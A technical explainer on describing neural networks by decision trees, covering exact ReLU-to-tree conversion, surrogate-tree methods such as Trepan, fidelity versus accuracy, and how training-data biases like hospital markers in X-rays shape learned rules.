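# Explaining Neural Networks by Decision Trees and Their Training Data

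## What does it mean to explain a network by a decision tree and its training data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer sets by working through examples. People use neural networks to read medical scans, score essays and, with the largest networks, write text. The weights can be printed out, but a list of millions of numbers gives little idea of why one scan came out positive and another negative. One way to explain the network is to describe it by a decision tree, a chart of yes/no tests that a person can follow by hand, and then ask which properties of the training data (the examples the network learned from) led to those tests. The tree describes what the network does. Showing how the training data led it to do that requires a different kind of evidence.

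### Networks and trees

A neural network is made of units, or neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum s. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit), that function is max(0, s), so the unit is on and outputs s when s is positive, and is otherwise off and outputs 0. For example, suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and constant −3. Inputs 4 and 1 give 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so the unit is on and outputs 4. Inputs 1 and 1 give −2, so the unit is off and outputs 0. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the one before. An input's activation pattern is the record of which hidden units, those between input and output, are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, each of the network's final scores is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

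A decision tree starts with a test at its root. The result sends the input down one of two branches to another test, and so on until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) defines each test as a comparison of one input variable with a threshold, called a single-variable split. The tests along a path combine into a rule, such as "if age is over 50 and blood pressure is at most 140, then risk is low." A multivariate split, also called an oblique split, instead tests a weighted sum of variables, such as whether 0.7 × age + 0.2 × blood pressure is over 60. Multivariate splits are harder to read, but they are the natural form for a network because a first-layer ReLU unit is on when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold.

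An equivalent tree comes from the network's weights and gives the same output as the network on every input it covers; *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a proof that *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023)

 sets out as a formal theorem, namely that every feedforward ReLU network has such a tree. A surrogate tree comes from the network's answers. Someone runs the network on many inputs, writes down the outputs, and trains an ordinary tree on the pairs, so the result imitates the network only approximately. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also describes a middle course: demand exact agreement, but only in regions of the input space where real cases are plausible.

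### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which an explanation and the network give the same output, true or not. For a tree T, a network f and n test inputs,

fidelity = (number of test inputs x with T(x) = f(x)) / n,

and putting the true label in place of f(x) turns this into the tree's accuracy. Where the output is a number and not a class, researchers often report R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the explanation reproduces.

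A tree can have high accuracy but low fidelity to the network. Craven and Shavlik measured both in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), which introduced a tree-building method called Trepan. One of their four tasks was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6% of the test examples and the tree on 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7%. Because the task has two classes, these figures imply that the network was wrong and the tree right on about 5.7% of the examples. The network was wrong on 9.4% in total, so someone who studied the tree to learn where the network fails would have missed roughly six in ten of its errors.

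Many different models can reach nearly the same accuracy on the same data. Such a collection is called a Rashomon set, and its members may still differ in structure, fairness and their answers on individual cases. A tree's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it describes this network rather than some other good classifier.

A surrogate can also match a network closely but predict the true outcomes much less accurately than the network does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a weighted sum of the inputs to the network's outputs. The weighted sum reproduced the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, it reached only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a weighted sum fitted directly to the data. Eshbaugh's surrogates are linear formulas, but the same point applies to trees.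 The surrogate's poor accuracy doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the network does. But the surrogate missed a small part of the network's behaviour that contained its whole advantage over a simpler model, which was presumably the reason for using a network.

A fidelity figure also means little without the distribution of the data it was measured on. In Eshbaugh's second real-data experiment, on California house prices, the surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 within the income range used for training and 0.29 on the lowest-income tenth. Rare classes cause a related problem. If a network flags 2 scans in 100, a tree with a single leaf marked "negative" agrees with it 98% of the time but explains nothing. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists computing fidelity separately for each class as a remedy.

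Bastani and colleagues argue that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" inside it, but matching outputs are not enough to show this. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes/no questions about short passages, deleting one sentence at a time and measuring how much each model's answer changed. Across pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions, so models that agreed on an answer often depended on different sentences. The study used language models as surrogates for one another, but a tree known only to give the same outputs as a network may likewise depend on different parts of the input. We can test this by changing the inputs and checking whether the outputs of the tree and the network still change together.

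### What an explanation has to do

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, named predictive accuracy and comprehensibility as two of the criteria that researchers most often applied to learned models. When a model is used to explain an existing network, fidelity to that network replaces accuracy as a criterion, and comprehensibility still matters. Anyone who wants to repair the network or judge whether a rule is legitimate also needs to know where the rule came from.

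Faithfulness and readability pull against each other. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that a perfectly complete explanation of a network always exists: publish every weight and every operation. For ResNet, an image classifier well known at the time, that would mean about 50 million weights and 10 billion arithmetic operations per image. Surrogate methods usually write the compromise as a single quantity to minimise,

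disagreement with the network + λ × size of the explanation,

where λ is the price put on size. A person has to choose λ. Nothing in the network or the data fixes it, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that surrogates with high fidelity often grow complex and lose readability.

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) compares four surrogates for a network that grades student essays, all using the same observable properties of the text. Random forests, which average the answers of many trees, reached R² values of 0.81 to 0.95 on essays not used for fitting. Small weighted sums, which a teacher could check by hand, captured much less of the network's scoring. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to offer a simplified description in order to win trust when its users cannot understand its limitations. Anyone who offers a tree as an explanation should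 therefore at least report its fidelity and the data distribution on which it was measured.

Where a rule came from is a separate matter, and a perfect score on the other two demands does not settle it.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a team trains a network on 1,000 chest X-rays to detect a lung disease. Hospital A supplied 500 of the X-rays, of which 450 are positive, and its machine prints a small marker in the corner of each. Hospital B supplied the other 500, of which 50 are positive, and these have no marker. The rule "marker means disease, no marker means healthy" is right on 450 X-rays from each hospital, or 90% overall, without using the lungs at all. On 1,000 X-rays where marker and disease are unrelated, with 250 of each combination, the rule is right on 500.

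Suppose the network learned exactly this rule. The tree that explains it has one test and two leaves. Its fidelity is 100% on both sets of films, although its accuracy drops from 90% on the original films to 50% on the balanced ones. A second tree tests for cloudy patches in the lungs and is right on 90% of films wherever they come from. It is as accurate as the network on the original films, but if the two err independently, they agree on only 82% of those films (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and on half of the balanced ones. A radiologist would much rather use the second tree, but it is a false description of this network.

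A reader learns from the one-test tree that the network uses the marker, but not why the marker predicted disease. The reader has to find the reason in the collection record, which in this story shows that hospital A sent films from a ward for diagnosed patients, while hospital B sent films from routine check-ups.

Researchers met this problem in practice during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that did well on new films from their own data source lost half of their predictive performance on films from other hospitals. A second dataset, drawn from a single region, produced a similar gap, which the researchers had not expected. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks still exploited differences between data sources after the team had removed several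 known ones, such as the age gap between patient groups. It suggests that one cause may be an X-ray machine in a dedicated COVID-19 ward that leaves a recognisable signature on every film, which is very close to the invented case. The images alone could not confirm this hypothesis. The first study therefore calls for routine reporting of metadata on patients, hospital systems and image processing.

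### Bias, provenance and influence

The link between marker and disease in the invented films is a training-data bias, a systematic property of the training set that a model can learn. Other such biases include stereotypes in text and a shortage of examples from some group. "Bias" can also refer to a bias term, the constant added in each unit of a network, such as the −3 in the unit above. Google's machine-learning glossary warns readers not to confuse the two. Setting every bias term to zero would not change the imbalance between the hospitals.

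Provenance is the record, made before any model is trained, of where the training data came from and how people collected and processed them. Influence is the change in a model's behaviour that would result from removing or reweighting particular training examples, so it is always specific to a model or training procedure. Training data attribution covers methods that estimate which examples were responsible for a behaviour, usually without retraining the model for each question.

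The X-ray example shows how much the provenance of training data can differ from its influence. Removing one positive film from hospital A leaves the marker rule right on 899 of 999 films, which is still 90%, so that film has almost no influence on the rule. Removing 400 positive films from hospital A and 400 negative films from hospital B leaves each hospital with 50 of each kind. The marker is then useless for prediction, and there is no systematic reason for a network trained from scratch on the remaining films to use it. The 800 films therefore have a great deal of influence as a group. Even a perfect measurement of that influence would not show that hospital A's films came from a special ward. The collection record would show this, but it could not establish that the network had learned to use the marker.

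### What "tractable" can mean

One meaning is that a computer can build the explanation in reasonable time and memory. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) describes an exact conversion in which each hidden unit becomes a test and the tree grows exponentially with the size of the network. With one yes/no test per unit, ten units allow up to 1,024 leaves and thirty allow more than a billion. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) developed a faster exact method but still expect scaling problems with complex networks and image data. Checking an explanation can also take a lot of computation. The 2026 survey notes that a computer can quickly check whether two trees are equivalent, but that deciding whether one tree matches a given collection of voting trees is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

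Another meaning concerns the size of the explanation. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes (the points where the tree applies a test), but they also counted the symbols in the tests, because a tree with few nodes can still have very long tests. For example, a multivariate split on an image of 224 by 224 pixels is a single node but can have as many as 50,176 weights. Monke and colleagues accept that their exact trees may be too complex to understand directly, and use them to derive an importance score for each input variable.

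Finally, what an explanation can show depends on access to the model and its data. Bastani and colleagues only need to run the model on chosen inputs and observe the outputs. Converting a network exactly into a tree requires its weights, which companies seldom release for their leading models. Chlenski and colleagues even had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because neither gives users the probabilities behind its answers. An outside auditor without those probabilities can still build a surrogate tree from the answers alone and measure its fidelity. But the auditor would need help from whoever collected hospital A's films to learn that they came from a special ward.

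## Can a network be rewritten exactly as a decision tree?

A ReLU network can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree if the tree may use multivariate splits and hold a formula, not just a label, at each leaf. Within one activation pattern, each hidden unit multiplies its weighted sum by 1 if it is on or by 0 if it is off. The network then computes weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums of the inputs. Each pattern therefore has a single linear formula, and the splits only have to identify which pattern an input belongs to.

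The same argument is compact in matrix notation. Take a network with two hidden layers and weight matrices W0, W1 and W2. Let A1 and A2 be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then

output = W2 · A2 · W1 · A1 · W0 · x,

where an extra input fixed at 1 takes care of the constants. A1 and A2 change only when some unit switches on or off. Between switches the whole product is one fixed matrix, and so is each shorter product such as W1 · A1 · W0, which gives the tests for the units of the second hidden layer directly in terms of the original inputs. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, calls these products effective weight matrices.

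### A worked conversion

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units, whose outputs it adds up:

f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x1 + x2 − 1).

The difference unit, relu(x1 − x2), is on when x1 is larger than x2. The sum unit, relu(x1 + x2 − 1), is on when the inputs add up to more than 1. The equivalent tree has the test "x1 − x2 > 0" at its root and the test "x1 + x2 − 1 > 0" on both branches, which gives four leaves.

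| Difference unit | Sum unit | Formula at the leaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | x1 − x2 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| on | on | 2·x1 − 1 |

For the input (0.8, 0.1), the difference x1 − x2 is 0.7, so the input follows the "yes" branch at the root. The sum minus 1 is −0.1, so it follows the "no" branch at the next test and reaches the leaf x1 − x2, which gives 0.7. The network computes the same number, relu(0.7) + relu(−0.1) = 0.7 + 0. The tree also matches the network for inputs exactly on a border, because the formulas on the two sides agree there. When x1 equals x2, for example, the formulas differ only by the term x1 − x2, which is 0.

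Deeper layers make the tree more complicated. Suppose we add a second hidden layer with a single unit, relu(f − 0.5), and use it as the output. This unit becomes a different test at each of the four old leaves, because f has a different formula at each. Where only the difference unit is on, the test is x1 − x2 > 0.5. Where only the sum unit is on, it is x1 + x2 > 1.5, and where both are on, it is x1 > 0.75. Where both are off, the test is 0 > 0.5, which no input can pass. The new tree therefore has eight leaves, but inputs can reach only seven of them. The input (0.8, 0.1) turns on only the difference unit and passes the test there, since 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 is more than 0.5, and the new output is 0.2.

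### How many leaves

The tree for a network with n hidden units has at most 2^n leaves, one for each possible activation pattern. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units alone gives 2^64 branches, or about 18 quintillion, and calls this intractable.

The true number can be far smaller when the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on or off across a straight line in the plane. A plane cut by n lines has at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, which is 4 for two units, as in the example, and 2,081 for 64. The lines for units in later layers can bend, which makes the pieces harder to count. Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that in a ReLU network with n units, d inputs and random starting weights, the average number of patterns grows no faster than roughly n^d, however the units are divided into layers. In their experiments, the counts during training were of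 a similar order.

This helps with two or three inputs but not with many. With 54 inputs, a single layer of 64 units can in principle produce nearly all 2^64 combinations. The problem is worse for images. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small filter at every position, and each position counts as a separate unit. A layer with 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, applied to an image of 28 by 28 pixels, has 32 × 26 × 26 = 21,632 units, and the tree needs a level of tests for each.

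### The early conversions

In *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass gave two algorithms for converting fully connected ReLU classifiers into decision trees. One is exact, and the other is approximate but produces a less complex tree. The exact algorithm, which later work calls ECDT, became the standard for comparison. In 2022, Aytekin extended the argument to convolutional networks, skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and recurrent networks. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, so they need one test per unit per step. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) includes a proof that also covers networks whose single output unit applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive, so the tree can predict the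 class from the sign of the leaf formula.

Aytekin's smallest example shows how informative an exact tree can be when it is small. He trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute y = x², using 5,000 values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. The units were leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by a small number (here 0.3) instead of replacing them with 0, so they too have two linear pieces. Four units give 16 leaves. Many of these were impossible to reach: after the test x < −1.16 succeeds, for instance, there is no point in asking whether x < 0.32. Removing the impossible paths left five leaves:

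| Range of x | Network's formula |
| --- | --- |
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Aytekin concludes that the network did not learn the symmetry of the problem, since the borders are not symmetrical around 0, and that its approximation must get worse as x moves beyond the outer borders. The formulas give about 32 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100, and about −0.23 at x = 0.11, although no square is negative. Trying inputs could also have revealed these errors, but the tree shows that there are only five cases to check and gives the exact range of each.

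Aytekin's other example, a network that separates two interlocking half-moons of points, produced a larger tree. Some of its leaves contained no training data, so the network had fixed answers for regions without training data. The tree needed about 8 multiplications and additions per input, compared with 25 for the network, but it stored 39 numbers, compared with the network's 15. This storage gap widens quickly as networks grow, because the tree stores every possible path while the network stores only its weights.

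### How RENTT builds the tree

Monke and colleagues try to avoid the exponential growth by building only the branches that real examples reach. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), takes the network's weights and a set of inputs, normally the training data, and works through the network one layer at a time.

Suppose we run RENTT on the four-leaf example with the training inputs (0.8, 0.1), (0.7, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.5). It starts with a root node that holds all four inputs and the test given by the first-layer weights. It then computes which hidden units each input switches on. The inputs (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2) switch on only the difference unit, (0.2, 0.4) switches on neither, and (0.9, 0.5) switches on both. For each of these three distinct patterns, RENTT multiplies the weights and the 1s and 0s to get the effective matrix for the next layer.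 It adds nodes only for these patterns. Each node stores its position in the tree, its activation pattern, its effective matrix and the training examples that reached it. The stored examples provide a first link between a rule and the data.

In a deeper network, RENTT repeats this for every hidden layer. It adds the new units to each example's pattern and creates nodes for the patterns that occur. After the last hidden layer, the effective matrix is the leaf's formula. If the network ends in a logistic function or a softmax (which turns a list of scores into probabilities), RENTT leaves it out of the tree and applies it to the leaf's result.

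In our example the tree has three leaves instead of four, because no training input switched on the sum unit alone. The saving is trivial here, but it grows with the network. Each training example can create nodes only along its own path, which has one node per hidden unit. The tree therefore has at most as many nodes as the number of examples times the number of hidden units, plus the root, however many patterns the network could produce.

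### Measurements and extrapolations

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with ECDT on three small classification tasks: iris flowers (150 examples), diabetes (768) and car acceptability (1,728). They trained ten networks of each size, converted them on a workstation with 96 GB of memory, and plotted time and memory against the number of hidden units, x. They fitted a power of x to the results for only the larger networks in each series.

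| | ECDT | RENTT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime grows as | x^18.9 to x^19.0 | x^1.3 to x^1.5 |
| Memory grows as | x^8.6 to x^8.7 | x^1.7 to x^1.9 |
| Extrapolated runtime for 10,000 units | more than 10^49 years | about 3 to 30 minutes |
| Extrapolated memory for 10,000 units | more than 10^23 GB | 31 to 630 GB |

On these fits, doubling the number of hidden units multiplies RENTT's runtime by less than 3 and ECDT's by about half a million. Monke and colleagues could not complete ECDT's conversions for larger networks on their hardware.

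The figures for 10,000 units, however, are extrapolated from the fitted lines, and the upper memory estimate is more than six times what the workstation had. Monke and colleagues report tree sizes only for nine much smaller networks. Eight of them had 12 hidden units (8 in one layer and 4 in the next), and their trees had between 39 and 398 nodes. The ninth, which predicted the type of forest on a patch of land from 54 variables such as elevation and soil type, had 96 hidden units (64 and 32), and its tree had 7,638,684 nodes.

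The forest result also gives a reason to doubt the extrapolation. RENTT's growth is slow largely because the number of nodes is capped. With at most 1,728 examples, the tree can only grow in proportion to the number of units. Memory grows somewhat faster, probably because each node stores larger matrices. But the forest data contain 581,012 examples, over 300 times as many as the largest of the three tasks behind the fitted lines. A network with 10,000 hidden units and this much data could need a few hundred times more memory than the extrapolation suggests, if its examples share few branches. Networks of this size usually have large training sets, so this is the more realistic case.

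### Inputs without a branch

The drawback of RENTT's saving is that the tree covers only the patterns that occurred in the data. In the four-point example, the new input (0.5, 0.9) turns the difference unit off and the sum unit on, so the network returns 0.4. The tree has no leaf for this pattern and returns nothing. Monke and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that one can add the missing branch when such an input appears. This requires the original network's weights, so the tree can't fully replace the network.

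Monke and colleagues report that the trees and networks had the same accuracy on every task, for example 88% on the forest data and 94% on the cars, and that their outputs agreed up to rounding. This confirms that the conversion is correct on the inputs it covers. It doesn't measure how often a new input would lack a branch, because they used both the training data and the test data to decide which branches to keep. Building the tree from training data alone and counting the test inputs that fall outside it would give an estimate.

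Some indirect evidence suggests that the answer matters. RENTT keeps only nodes that at least one example visits, so the forest tree has at most 581,012 leaves and fewer than 581,012 nodes where the path divides. This leaves about 6.5 million nodes, or 85% of the tree, where every example that reached them went the same way. At some of these nodes the other outcome is impossible, as with the test 0 > 0.5 in the worked example. At others it is possible, but no example produced it. RENTT does not distinguish between the two kinds.

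The tests along a path are linear inequalities, so standard software can determine whether any input satisfies all of them. If none does, the path is impossible, and removing only such paths produces a tree that is exact for every input. Rust Digger's page on *affinitree* (2023) describes an open-source library that extracts trees from networks with ReLU and similar units and includes this kind of pruning. Monke and colleagues considered the same approach but expect it to increase runtime and memory use significantly.

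A better implementation is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) notes that it can be NP-hard to verify even simple statements about a network's inputs and outputs, such as that no input in some range produces an output above a limit. A complete equivalent tree would make this easy, because one could check the linear formula at each leaf in turn. A method that quickly built a complete tree for every ReLU network would therefore also solve these verification problems quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

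### Smooth units and attention

Aytekin's abstract claims that a network "with any activation function" has an equivalent tree, but nobody can build or read that tree if the activation function is a smooth curve. Many networks use such a curve in place of the ReLU, such as tanh, which is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. A smooth curve has no straight pieces, but Aytekin treats it as having infinitely many. Even a single unit then needs a node with infinitely many branches, and Aytekin concedes that this "might not be a useful result".

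One can replace the curve with straight segments, but then the tree matches the modified network exactly and the original only approximately. Better approximations need more segments, which increases the number of possible patterns. With 10 segments per unit, a network with 12 hidden units has up to 10^12 patterns, compared with 4,096 for ReLUs. Monke and colleagues therefore recommend ReLU-type units.

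Attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different words in a text, raises a different difficulty. It multiplies numbers derived from one word by numbers derived from another to get a score for the pair, converts the scores into shares with a softmax, and uses the shares to weight further numbers derived from the words. If x comes from one word and y from another, the result depends on the product x · y, which is not a weighted sum of x and y. Knowing which units are on and off doesn't turn the product into one. The softmax also applies exponentials, which are not weighted sums either.

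Normalisation, the rescaling of values inside a network, can cause the same problem. Aytekin folds it into the neighbouring weights, arguing that it is linear after training. This is true of batch normalisation, which by then uses fixed numbers. Layer normalisation, common in language models, is not linear because it divides by the spread of the values for the current input. Neither Aytekin nor Monke and colleagues derive a tree for attention, and the theorem for ReLU networks doesn't apply to models that use attention. Monke and colleagues extend the mathematics to convolutional and recurrent networks, but their program so far handles only fully connected ones.

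### From unreadable splits to feature importance

A person may not be able to use the tree even if it is exact and fits in the computer's memory. In the forest tree, each test is a weighted sum of 54 variables plus a constant, and one input passes through 96 tests. To follow a single decision, a reader would have to work through 96 × 55 = 5,280 numbers, nearly as many as the network's total of about 5,800 weights and constants. The tree may have hundreds of thousands of such paths.

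To get around this problem, Monke and colleagues derive two kinds of importance score from their trees. A variable's effect is its weight in the leaf's formula, or how much the output changes when the variable increases by one unit. Its contribution is the effect times the variable's value. In the worked example, the input (0.8, 0.1) has the leaf formula x1 − x2, so the effects are 1 and −1 and the contributions are 0.8 and −0.1. The output is the sum of the contributions plus the leaf's constant, which is 0 here, giving 0.7.

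These scores are exact within a leaf, but they don't describe its borders. At (0.9, 0.5) the formula is 2·x1 − 1, so x2 has no effect. But if x2 falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the sum unit switches off and the output rises from 0.8 to 0.85. A user who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that x2 is irrelevant to this input. The missing information is in the tests on the tree's path, which the summary leaves out.

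The scores may also not need a tree, because a variable's effect within a leaf is the slope of the network's output, which ordinary machine-learning software computes directly from the network. Aytekin cites earlier work that used this slope to obtain a linear description of a network around a single input. The tree is useful for finding which inputs share a formula, or how far an input is from the next border. Monke and colleagues mention measuring this distance and explaining what would have to change for a different outcome, but leave both for future work.

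The score for the whole network is an average of the contributions within each activation pattern, then averaged over the patterns. Every pattern counts equally, so one with a single example has as much weight as one with a thousand. The result may differ a good deal from a variable's importance for a typical input.

Monke and colleagues compared their method, RENTT, with LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, three common methods that estimate importance by changing the inputs and observing the output. For a network trained to compute the absolute value of x, RENTT recovered the correct slopes of −1 and 1. SHAP and BreakDown measured contributions from the average output, 0.5, while RENTT starts from the leaf's constant, 0. Once the researchers corrected for this difference, both methods agreed with RENTT. On the more complex tasks, the differences from RENTT were much larger, from about 150% to over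 10,000% of the typical score. Monke and colleagues treat their own scores as the ground truth and the differences as errors in the other methods. That seems too strong, since the baselines still differ in these comparisons, and a score for one leaf measures something different from a score that compares an input with the average case. They note that "importance" has several meanings.

Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They applied the three methods to each network and its equivalent tree, expecting identical scores, but BreakDown's scores differed by more than 200% on the flower, wine and car tasks. They conclude that the methods depend on how a model is implemented. But the methods use only a model's outputs, so two models that always give the same output must get the same scores, apart from variation due to random sampling. Either the tree and the network gave different outputs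 for some of the inputs used by the methods, or the comparison handled their outputs differently. Branches missing from the pruned tree are one possible cause, because the methods combine values from different examples into artificial inputs, which may well have patterns that never occurred in the data. However, BreakDown's scores were almost identical on the diabetes task, so missing branches can't be the full explanation unless they happened not to affect that task. Repeating the test with a tree that covers every reachable pattern would show how much of the difference comes from the pruning.

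## How closely can a small tree imitate a network?

On tasks with 13 to 64 input variables, trees of about ten tests have agreed with small neural networks on roughly 86 to 96% of new cases. These are surrogate trees, so their builder can fix their size in advance but must accept some disagreement with the network. Images are harder because a single pixel carries very little information. The most accurate trees for images test the network's internal features instead.

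### Trepan

An ordinary tree-building program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, which run out quickly as the tree grows. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik used 303 patient records for one of their tasks, diagnosing heart disease. With about 270 of them for training, the eight tests in the fourth row of a full tree would have about 34 records each to go on. Their method, Trepan, gets around this shortage by inventing patients and having the network label them. It works as follows:

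1. Run the network on its training examples and replace their true labels with the network's answers. Start with a single leaf that holds all of them.
2. Pick the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples arrive there, invent more inputs that satisfy every test on the path, and label them with the network.
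4. Choose the test that best separates the network's classes, and turn the leaf into a node with two new leaves.
5. Query the network further in each new leaf. Close the leaf if there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of its inputs have the same class. Otherwise, return it to the candidates for step 2.
6. Stop when no candidates remain or the tree has 15 tests.

For example, a leaf that receives half of all inputs and has a fidelity of 95% scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. A leaf that receives 10% of inputs and has a fidelity of 60% scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so Trepan expands the second leaf first.

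Trepan's tests can also combine several conditions. An "m-of-n" test succeeds when at least m of its n conditions hold, such as at least two of chest pain, age over 60 and high blood pressure. Such a test resembles a unit in a network, except that every condition has the same weight. A tree with only single-variable splits needs five tests to express the same rule. To find an m-of-n test, Trepan starts with the best single condition and adds others as long as the separation improves.

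| Task | Input variables | Fidelity | Tests per tree | Conditions in those tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 13 | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 57 | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 15 | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

The figures are averages over several splits of the data. On the protein-coding task, a standard program that learned a tree directly from the data used 155 tests and was right on 90.3% of new examples, while Trepan's tree used ten tests and was right on 91.4%. Trepan's extra queries seem to have helped a good deal on this task.

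The networks were tiny by later standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. Craven and Shavlik chose the number of hidden units, which could be zero, by what worked best on the data. A network without hidden units compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which a single multivariate split could express exactly. They don't report how often they chose zero.

### Which inputs to ask about

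Trepan generates an input by drawing each variable separately, using values common in the training data. It ignores most links between variables, so it may query the network with unrealistic inputs, such as a six-year-old with a pension. This matters because a tree's fidelity can change a lot with the inputs used to build or test it.

Suppose a network gives a discount to people who are over 65 and retired. Half the population is over 65, half is retired, and for 95% of people both are true or both are false. A tree with the single test "over 65" disagrees with the network only about people over 65 who still work. They are 2.5% of the population, so the tree's fidelity is 97.5%. If we instead generate people by drawing age and retirement separately, as Trepan does, a quarter of them are over 65 and still work, so the same tree's fidelity is 75%.

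Both sets of inputs have drawbacks for building the tree. With real people, a second test on retirement improves fidelity by only 2.5 percentage points, so a small tree may leave it out, and its reader would never learn that the network uses retirement. With invented people, the second test is obviously worthwhile, but in a larger problem Trepan could use up its 15 tests on combinations that hardly ever occur.

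The example also shows that a tree can match a network's outputs while computing them differently. A tree with the single test "retired" also has a fidelity of 97.5% on real people. This tree and the "over 65" tree use different variables, and neither uses the network's rule. If we change only the retirement status of a retired person over 65, the network's answer changes but the "over 65" tree's answer does not.

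Bastani and colleagues produce more realistic queries by describing the training data as a mixture of clusters. Within a cluster, each variable follows a bell curve, independently of the others. The clusters can differ, so one might hold young workers and another old pensioners. To expand a leaf, the algorithm calculates how much of each cluster satisfies the tests on the leaf's path and picks a cluster with the corresponding probability. It then draws each variable from the part of its bell curve that the tests allow.

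Every input drawn this way reaches the intended leaf. An earlier method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and throws away those that reach other leaves. If one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf, it takes about a million draws to get 1,000 usable ones.

Bastani and colleagues tested their method on five neural networks, among other models, and in each case got higher fidelity than CART, a standard tree-building program. For classification they report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed and false positives, and they treat the network's answers as correct. Their trees scored 0.956 on breast cancer (CART scored 0.949), 0.997 on skin disease (CART 0.964) and 0.842 on prostate cancer (CART 0.820). These gains are modest, and the data sets are small, with at most 569 records each. The results table doesn't give the sizes of the networks or the trees.

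Bastani and colleagues also measured how much the tree depends on the random draws. They extracted ten trees from the same model, a random forest that predicts diabetes, and compared them node by node. On average, 52% of the tests were identical when the algorithm drew 2,000 inputs for each estimate, and 67% when it drew 20,000. They prove that as the number of inputs grows, the trees converge to the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited inputs, but that tree may still differ from the model.

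These methods all need some data to model the inputs on, which the owner may be unable to share for privacy reasons. An I-Net (interpretation network), which Marton and colleagues adapted to decision trees in 2022, is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and outputs a tree. Its developers first train it to produce trees that agree with many networks fitted to artificial data. It can then produce a tree for a new network without any of that network's training data.

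But the I-Net needs the network's weights, and because it takes a fixed number of them, a network with a different architecture needs a different I-Net. The choice of inputs still matters, since the I-Net's trees are likely to be best on tasks that resemble the artificial data. Without real data, nobody can check how closely the tree matches the network on the inputs the network will receive in use.

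### Soft trees

In 2017, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, tried to imitate networks that recognise images. Their main task was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Each node of their tree computes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels and sends the image to the right with probability

p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w · x + b))),

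where x is the image, w the node's weights, b a constant and β a number that controls how sharp the decision is. If the weighted sum plus b is 0, the image is equally likely to go either way. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree outputs those of the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

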